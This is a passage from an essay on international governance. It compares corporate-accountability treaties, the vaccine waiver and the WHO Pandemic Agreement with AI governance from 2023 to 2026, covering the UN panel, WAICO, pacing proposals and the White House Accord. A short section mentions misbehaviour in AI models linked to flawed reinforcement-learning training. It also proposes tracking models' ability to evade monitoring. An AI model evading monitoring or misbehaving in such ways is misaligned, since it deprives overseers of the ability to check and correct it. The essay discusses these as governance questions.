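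The villagers depended on English law for that result. Article 9 of the draft treaty, on jurisdiction, would make a similar route more widely available. A proposed paragraph would let a court hear a case when the victims have no other court to turn to, a rule known as *forum necessitatis*. One proposal for Article 8, on liability, would make parent companies jointly liable for harm across their global value chains, so that victims could recover the whole sum from the parent. Article 11 decides which law the court applies, and some delegations want it to be the law most favourable to the victims.

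CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) describes wide support for the proposal on parent companies and an emerging consensus on *forum necessitatis*. CIDSE is a network of Catholic development organisations that campaigns for the treaty, so its account may be too hopeful. The paper also records a dispute over phrases in Article 7, on access to remedy, that tie the duty to domestic law. Such phrases would let a government sign the treaty and keep most of its existing law, much as paragraph 4.4 of the technology code would have done.

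The debate over these articles reverses an argument from the 1980s, when developing countries wanted their own courts to hear disputes about foreign companies and Western governments wanted cases to go abroad. In the treaty talks, victims' advocates from developing countries want access to foreign courts, while companies often prefer to face a claim where the harm occurred. The change makes sense because the claimants are now people such as those living near a mine, rather than the mine's owners.

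Article 14 revives the question of investment treaties. Under a bilateral treaty, for example, the owner of a polluting mine could claim compensation from a government that closes it. Mexico supports a clause giving human rights obligations priority over trade and investment agreements, while Arab states have urged consistency with governments' existing commitments. Other disputes have no counterpart in the codes. Gulf states oppose any mention of sexual orientation and gender identity, several delegations resist a paragraph against corporate influence on policy, and governments disagree about how extensively to mention the environment.

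A compilation of the *Updated draft legally binding instrument* shows which states support which wording, and they disagree from the first paragraph of the preamble. Chile, Panama and Malawi support a paragraph that only reaffirms the principles of the UN Charter. Egypt, Cuba, Bolivia and Iran want it to mention sovereign equality and territorial integrity as well.

### Attendance and the state of the draft

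The European Union walked out of the working group's first session in 2015, and the United States stayed away until 2021. European delegates now comment on nearly every article but have no authority to negotiate. *Hope in dark times*, an account of the October 2025 session by the Irish charity Trócaire, reports that the EU has failed eleven times to approve a negotiating mandate. The EU passed its own corporate due diligence law in 2024 and has since moved to weaken it. European governments can therefore choose how strictly to regulate large companies in their market without conceding anything to a UN majority.

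Sixty-three states attended that session, compared with about eighty at the special session on the corporate code in 1983, when the UN had fewer members. About 35 attended a consultation in May 2026. According to ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026), Colombia, Mexico and Palestine consistently pressed for stronger wording there, and Brazil and Uruguay later joined them. A campaigner quoted by the network complained of unhelpful contributions from Saudi Arabia, Japan, Britain and Russia. However, NOVA BHRE's *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights* lists Russia and China as consistent supporters, though a government may support having a treaty and still resist the clauses that would make it effective.

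Business groups also attend the talks. In *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, Friends of the Earth International accuses corporate lobbyists of entering as non-governmental organisations. Campaigners enter by the same formal route, though, and the corporate code's negotiators also heard from both business and unions.

The twelfth session of the treaty negotiations met in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. The latest full draft treaty is still the one from July 2023, the fifth since 2018 according to the chronology in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*. Delegates also have suggested rewording of selected articles from the chair, Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez of Ecuador, who plans a revised draft in 2027. Before the session, CIDSE (2026) asked negotiators to put substance before speed.

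Some supporters want to go further. *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* (Huruy, 2026) reports from Geneva that an international court for transnational corporations came up during the session. Western governments once rejected a UN commission that could only clarify the wording of a voluntary code, so they seem very unlikely to accept a court.

### The Covid-19 vaccine waiver

Technology transfer became urgent again in 2020. On 2 October that year, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive the parts of TRIPS that protect patents, copyright, industrial designs and confidential information, for any product used against Covid-19. The waiver would have lasted until most of the world's people were immune. More than a hundred countries came to support it. The European Union, Britain, Switzerland, Japan and, at first, the United States opposed it.

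This looked much like the Group of 77 against Group B, with exceptions on both sides. Brazil, then under President Jair Bolsonaro, opposed the proposal. In May 2021 the Biden administration announced it would support a waiver for vaccines. The European Union continued to argue that patents were not the main obstacle and that TRIPS already allowed compulsory licences, by which a government lets another manufacturer use a patent without the owner's consent.

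The decision ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 was far narrower than the request. It covered patents on vaccines, but not tests, treatments or manufacturing know-how in general. It mainly lifted, for five years, a rule that goods made under a compulsory licence must go mostly to the domestic market. Developing countries could use it, but the decision encouraged those that already made vaccines to opt out, and China did. Ministers gave themselves six months to decide on tests and treatments, but never reached agreement. The vaccine shortage had largely ended by the time the decision was adopted, and no country appears to have used it.

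Even the original waiver proposal might have produced few extra doses quickly, because a waiver can remove a patent owner's right to object but cannot make the owner explain its manufacturing process. Moderna, an American company, promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach others how to make its vaccine. The WHO then supported a laboratory in Cape Town, Afrigen, which reproduced the vaccine from public information by early 2022, but only in laboratory quantities and with years of development and trials still ahead. AstraZeneca, by contrast, licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India and cooperated with it, and the Institute made more than a billion doses.

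### "Mutually agreed"

Know-how was therefore a central subject when WHO members began negotiating a pandemic treaty in 2022. Rich countries with large drug industries wanted technology transfer on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms". They argued that companies would invest less in new medicines if they expected to lose control of them, and that nobody can transfer complicated know-how well against its owner's will.

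Many developing countries accepted "mutually agreed" but opposed "voluntary". They feared that a company could cite "voluntary" against any government that used compulsory powers in an emergency, including powers that TRIPS allows. Rich countries kept such powers for themselves. Germany, for example, had given its health ministry emergency authority over patents in March 2020.

The negotiators settled the point in April 2025 with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed" to mean "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without affecting rights and obligations under other international agreements. Drug companies secured wording that makes transfers voluntary, and developing countries kept their right to issue compulsory licences. Under Article 11, governments promise to promote and encourage transfers, but the treaty gives no country a right to receive technology from a company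 that refuses.

The footnote is somewhat like the 1983 proposal that states pay compensation under "the applicable legal rules", because each side could read its own position into it. The footnote was more likely to succeed because existing treaties already settled most of what it left open. The seabed treaty had required companies to transfer technology, and the main home countries did not join until that duty was removed. The pandemic negotiators had no realistic chance of getting a stronger obligation.

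On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO says is legally binding. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions. The United States did not take part because President Trump had ordered in January that it withdraw from the WHO.

### Samples for vaccines

In the agreement's other bargain, developing countries can trade access to samples of a new virus or bacterium, or to its genetic sequence data. Vaccine makers need one or the other, and outbreaks often begin in poor countries. Indonesia used this leverage in late 2006, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO laboratories because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a WHO arrangement for influenza in 2011, under which companies that use the samples promise vaccines or other help.

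Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement would extend the exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and sequence data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

The ozone fund worked because rich countries needed the cooperation of China and India. Rich countries need early virus samples too, but a country that holds them has less power than one that controls its own future use of CFCs, because a genetic sequence can be copied endlessly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists put online in January 2020, without waiting for a physical sample. Once one country has published the data, it matters much less if another refuses to share.

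The apparently technical question of database access is hard because, if anyone can download a sequence anonymously, nobody can tell which companies owe vaccines in return. Developing countries have therefore wanted users to identify themselves and accept binding terms. Several rich countries have defended open access, which also helps researchers who have no product to sell.

Governments left the detailed rules to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it comes into force. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. The next month, Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the head of the WHO wrote to world leaders urging them to finish (IPS, *La OMS y Brasil urgen por acuerdo mundial ante futuras pandemias*, 2026).

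Member states had no consensus after the September meeting either. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports talks on laboratories, sequence databases and the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Delegates told him that positions were converging and the mood was calm. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes announced considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The annex remained unfinished, but governments reaffirmed their commitment to finish it in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

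Since late 2025 the United States has been signing health aid agreements with individual African governments, and it has sought access to samples as part of these deals. A government that depends on American money for HIV treatment cannot easily insist on vaccines in return. If enough countries agree, American companies could get the access to samples that the annex is meant to provide without accepting its obligations, much as investors used bilateral treaties to get what the corporate code had failed to provide.

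### China, India and Brazil as home countries

Developing countries' share of the world's outward direct investment rose from about 2 per cent in the early 1980s to nearly a third by the early 2020s, with China far ahead of the others. Indian drug makers supply much of the world's generic medicine, and Brazil's Vale is one of the largest mining companies. Vedanta, the company the Zambian villagers sued, was founded by an Indian businessman.

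China moved partly towards the Western position as it acquired companies to protect. In the late 1990s it began to accept full investor arbitration in its bilateral treaties, which gave its own firms more protection abroad. India moved away from that position, ending most of its investment treaties from 2016 after foreign companies had brought a series of claims. It now generally wants investors to try local courts first. Brazil has never ratified a treaty that lets investors take it to arbitration. Having large companies evidently does not determine a country's policy, since its government may also fear claims by foreign companies.

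On vaccines, these countries' interests as producers counted for more. India's proposed waiver would have helped its own manufacturers as well as poor patients, whereas in the 1970s most members of the Group of 77 had few firms ready to use the technology they demanded. China did not need the 2022 concession and could give it up with little loss. India also stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when its own epidemic worsened. African countries that had relied on the Serum Institute went short, which gave them reason to worry about suppliers in the South as well as in the North.

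The Pandemic Agreement would divide obligations along similar lines. A manufacturer in India, China or Brazil that joined the system would owe the WHO the same share of its output as one in Switzerland. The governments of those countries therefore have interests on both sides of the exchange, while a small African country with no vaccine industry has interests on only one. India, China and Brazil still often negotiate alongside poorer countries, which are likely to judge the annex by how many doses they receive, wherever those doses are made.

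## North and South in global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Several developing countries make vaccines, but only China has companies close to leading in AI. At the end of 2026, the most capable models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their closest rivals were Chinese firms such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

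Computing power is just as concentrated. According to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes a claim by two coalitions of campaigners that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity. That figure measures ownership, so it would include data centres that these companies run abroad.

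The main home countries of transnational corporations in the 1970s were mostly allies, whereas the two main home countries of AI companies are rivals and European countries are mainly hosts.

### The G7 code and the European convention

Rich countries wrote the first international code for AI developers, as they had for transnational corporations in 1976. In October 2023 the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its recommendations include looking for serious risks before releasing a system and publishing what the system can and cannot do.

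The OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues, G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted at Évian, France, a month later. China is outside the G7 process. India and Kenya did not help write the code either, but they belong to a group of about fifty governments that support it.

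The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead and opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) quotes the Council's Secretary General calling the convention an open treaty "with a potentially global reach". Countries from other continents, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Uruguay, helped to negotiate it, but China, India and the African countries did not.

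The convention is less strict with companies than with governments. Under the text printed by the Council of the European Union, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other firms, a party need only "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other measures it considers appropriate. This was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted to leave private companies out. Magliveras (2026) wrote in August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification under President Trump seems unlikely.

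### The summits

A series of summits drew in more countries. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain brought together 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, which signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is best known for companies' safety promises. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

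India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, which dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. In little more than two years, the hosts had shifted the summits' main subject from the dangers of AI to access to it. Governments could agree on access in general terms without restraining any developer.

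### Two resolutions and a compact

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In it, the Assembly asked governments not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, and encouraged them to help developing countries gain access to the technology.

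China led the other resolution, in July, with American support. It dealt with capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that suited Chinese companies facing American export controls.

That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. They committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding for capacity-building. They did not agree on the terms until August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that they created both bodies by consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable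 flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, such as capacity-building.

### The vote on the scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and review existing research in a yearly report. The General Assembly would normally have appointed them without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that two of the forty nominees were American.

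The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine explained that it objected to the Russian nominee. About seventy members did not vote, so the result was further from unanimous than it looks. Even so, the Western bloc of the 1970s had split. The United States opposed the panel, while Cyprus welcomed it on behalf of the EU and other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea.

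The panel published its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations because they thought including them would politicise the evidence.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. By either count, far more governments came than to the 1983 special session on the corporate code.

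The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", with a view to development and closing digital divides. Delegates had no draft rules to negotiate.

The result was a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging. First, AI has great promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Second, closing the divides in computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment and cooperation. Third, governments and others must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points do not commit governments to spend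 money or companies to change their conduct.

The difference was sharper in the preparations. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first. EJIL:Talk! reported a similar pattern in the speeches. Delegates repeatedly raised universal access to AI but proposed very little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security.

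The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. It currently has no mandate beyond that session, while the panel's members serve until February 2029.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile set up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened. Eight more had signed by the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China became the first to ratify the agreement in November, by which time there were 38 founding members.

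Magliveras, who analysed the agreement article by article, reports that WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its tasks are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, build capacity, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies and technical standards. Its Council will seek consensus but can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 members ratified and only the quorum of 26 attended, 18 votes could carry a decision. The organisation can accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves. The agreement needs only three ratifications to come into force.

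None of these functions regulates AI developers. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles, which the UN would then find hard to ignore. Such principles seem some way off, since its members have so far agreed mostly to cooperate. At a Brookings discussion that July, participants called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments.

Their remark that few African countries had joined is harder to accept. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the first 29, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed two weeks later. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President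 Xi Jinping announced in 2023.

The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. India joined in February 2026, and the coalition had 24 signatories by the end of June. Some governments want a place in both camps. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

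| Arrangement | Form | Who is in | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Voluntary code for developers | G7 countries and the EU, with about fifty governments in support | China and Russia |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States | China, India, Russia and almost all developing countries |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Bodies that report and discuss | All UN members | Nobody, though the United States objects to both |
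| Pax Silica, 2025 | Non-binding declaration | 24 signatories, including the United States, the EU, India and Argentina | China and Russia |
| WAICO, 2026 | Treaty creating an organisation | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia | The United States and all other Western countries |

### Who should make the rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back the use of the technology. The United States still sent a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Reagan administration negotiated over the corporate code for years before its successor tried to end the talks, whereas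 the Trump administration has objected before anyone has proposed a text.

The Group of 77 (2026) told the Dialogue that the UN "remains the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. It wanted member states at the centre, with full respect for their sovereignty and "policy space" (their freedom to choose policies). Developing countries took much the same position in the 1970s.

China supports that statement, since the group speaks for "the Group of 77 and China". The Chair's Statement from the Shanghai conference, printed in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), also gives the UN the central role and calls for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". China also hosts WAICO, a forum that the United States does not attend.

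The EU set rules for its own market in its AI Act of 2024. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it offered to share that experience and to learn from others. It wants companies, researchers and campaigners to take part alongside governments, and an approach "grounded in international human rights law". EJIL:Talk! points out that the Group of 77's statement does not mention human rights. Uruguay, which read that statement out, did mention them when it spoke for itself, so the omission probably reflects what the whole bloc could agree on.

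India is harder to place between North and South. At the Paris summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective global efforts on governance and standards. A year later in New Delhi, he emphasised each nation's sovereignty over its data. India belongs to the Group of 77, supports the G7 process and has joined Pax Silica. It has preferred to work through several forums and to host one itself.

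### Whether the rules should bind

None of the five now asks for a binding global treaty on AI, and Magliveras finds no discussion of one at the UN. This is a large change for the Group of 77, which insisted for years on a binding technology code. In its Geneva statement, the group calls transparency, accountability and human oversight essential. Unlike the demands of 1974, however, the statement places no duties on companies, and it does not mention AI companies.

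One explanation is that most of these governments want more AI than they can get and are reluctant to burden the suppliers. They softened their stance on foreign investors in the 1980s for a similar reason. China's association with the group may also matter, because strict global rules for developers would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones.

The EU accepts binding rules at home but proposed no global ones in Geneva. It has also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. The United States relies on voluntary arrangements with developers, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. India's guidelines of November 2025 depend on existing laws and voluntary measures.

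China regulates AI by law at home but uses gentler language internationally. The Shanghai statement advises leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and fit their models with guardrails. It goes further on commerce, suggesting that governments consider "international economic and trade rules for AI". Trade rules are usually binding, and these would help protect Chinese firms from exclusion. The technology code's history suggests that developing countries should examine such an offer closely, because trade negotiations produced TRIPS.

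### Whether access is part of the bargain

The Group of 77 calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asks for technology transfer, technical cooperation and fair access to data and digital infrastructure, and says the Global Dialogue on AI Governance should be judged by how many developing countries obtain them. It wants these countries to be able to develop and adapt AI as well as use it, but for funding it asks only for "innovative voluntary financing options". The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, also claims a share of the benefits for these countries. It warns that they could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

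China presents itself as the supplier of AI to the Global South. Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, and the Shanghai statement promotes open-source AI, but "on the basis of sound intellectual property protection" and with respect for "the independent choices of enterprises". Western governments have long used similar language about technology transfer. China adopted this language, as it did investor arbitration, once it had companies of its own to protect.

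The United States offers other countries access to AI as customers. Kratsios urged them to build "sovereign" AI on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). A buyer's sovereignty would depend on continued supply, which worries even America's partners. Participants in the Brookings discussion said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

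The EU told the Dialogue that it wanted "widely accessible AI" but promised no technology. It is spending on its own supercomputers to rely less on foreign ones. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said in Paris that governance is also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South".

Everyone except the United States thus treats wider access as an aim of global governance, and the United States is willing to sell access. But no government has offered access to countries that accept safety rules, or accepted such rules to get access. Kissinger's 1975 proposal and the ozone fund at least specified what each side would give.

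So far, developing countries have received most of their access to AI from companies. Participants at the Brookings discussion thought that open model releases had done more to build capacity abroad than Chinese diplomacy. They also saw Chinese developers becoming less open under commercial pressure. A government that relies on these models can keep versions it has already downloaded, but the WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not entitle it to later ones.

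## Rules for frontier AI developers compared with the corporate code

Since no major government is asking for a binding global treaty on AI, the main proposals for controlling frontier developers come from researchers and the developers themselves. These proposals range from an international inspectorate to a short list of voluntary promises.

### An inspectorate or a treaty

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants, measure the uranium and plutonium there, and check that nobody has diverted any to weapons. The agency cannot punish a government, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council.

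In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a similar body for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would inspect the most advanced projects and could restrict what developers released. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted the public to set the limits for such systems democratically. They also warned against applying the same standards to much weaker technology.

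Nuclear inspection is a limited precedent for an AI agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but does not require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse. In 2024 the UN's expert advisory body on AI considered an agency but did not recommend creating one yet, much as the Group of Eminent Persons had thought a treaty on corporations premature fifty years earlier.

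Some researchers want governments to go further and forbid the development of superintelligence until there is a known way to do it safely. A treaty banning it would usually limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, because inspectors can find and count large data centres more easily than they can judge software. Supporters accept that a ban would cost AI companies and their investors a great deal, but they think a race would be worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

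### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI made a less drastic proposal on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

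They suggested perplexity as a shared measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. During pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. During the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, its perplexity is 8. A lower figure means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

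Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own perplexity figures a week earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate on shared measures but thought a limit based on loss had three drawbacks. The most basic is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns in the second stage of training. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined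 measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises in that stage contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

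Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, so that a year's progress would take about 23 months.

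An alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) show how hard it would be to write such a rule. Counting everything an AI company does would be simple, but it would also restrict safety research. Any narrower definition gives companies an incentive to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than miss important ones.

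The idea of pacing, or slowing progress so that safety work can keep up, gained attention in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun the first step on its own. Amodei thinks parts of the second are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors that agree to slow down could break competition law.

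### The White House Accord

Of these arrangements, companies have signed only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX.

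The Accord has four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor assess it, and have a committee of its board oversee all of this. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have held the board meetings by the second date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

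President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, a signatory, called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

### Few home countries and many hosts

AI developers, like transnational corporations in the 1970s, are based in a few home countries and operate in many host countries, but the concentration is now more extreme. A dozen or more countries were home to large transnational corporations in the 1970s, while two are now home to nearly all the leading AI developers. Host countries could again win a vote at the UN but be unable to make the home countries carry out the result.

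Developing countries are less likely to use their votes as the Group of 77 did in 1974, because most of them now want more AI and have asked for little control over the companies that make it. Negotiations on rules for AI developers might therefore begin with less hostility than those on the corporate code did, but also with less interest, since these governments would be spending effort on rules that do not bring them the technology.

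### A code that comes first

A milder code is also likely to come first again, since the G7 adopted its code for developers in 2023 and the Accord followed. The OECD Guidelines of 1976 limited what Western governments would later accept at the UN. The Accord could similarly limit what the United States accepts, because American negotiators could answer any stricter proposal by saying that their companies already have auditors.

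The evidence that governments prefer such a code to regulation is more direct for the Accord than for the OECD Guidelines. For the Guidelines, it rests largely on one participant's later description of a "pre-emptive strike". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the Accord's launch, the American vice president openly praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

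An early code can also be strengthened later. The Accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the OECD's text became much stronger over fifty years. But unions and campaigners, who could bring complaints from outside, contributed a lot to that change. None of the Accord's four layers lets outsiders bring complaints. The auditor works for the company, and the reports go to its board.

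### Inspectors and company secrets

Western governments in the 1980s feared that a UN commission would act as a court judging their companies. A similar fear seems likely to return over AI, along with the worry that inspectors would learn secrets worth billions of dollars and pass them to a rival.

Even a company that invites an outside assessment can withhold evidence from the public. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under an arrangement that let Anthropic remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers.

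That assessor was friendly and came from the company's own country. Anthropic would be unlikely to show more to an agency with Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese company would be just as wary of American ones. Companies can reduce the problem by publishing some figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A UN body could use such figures, but someone would still need to confirm them.

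### State-owned companies and state projects

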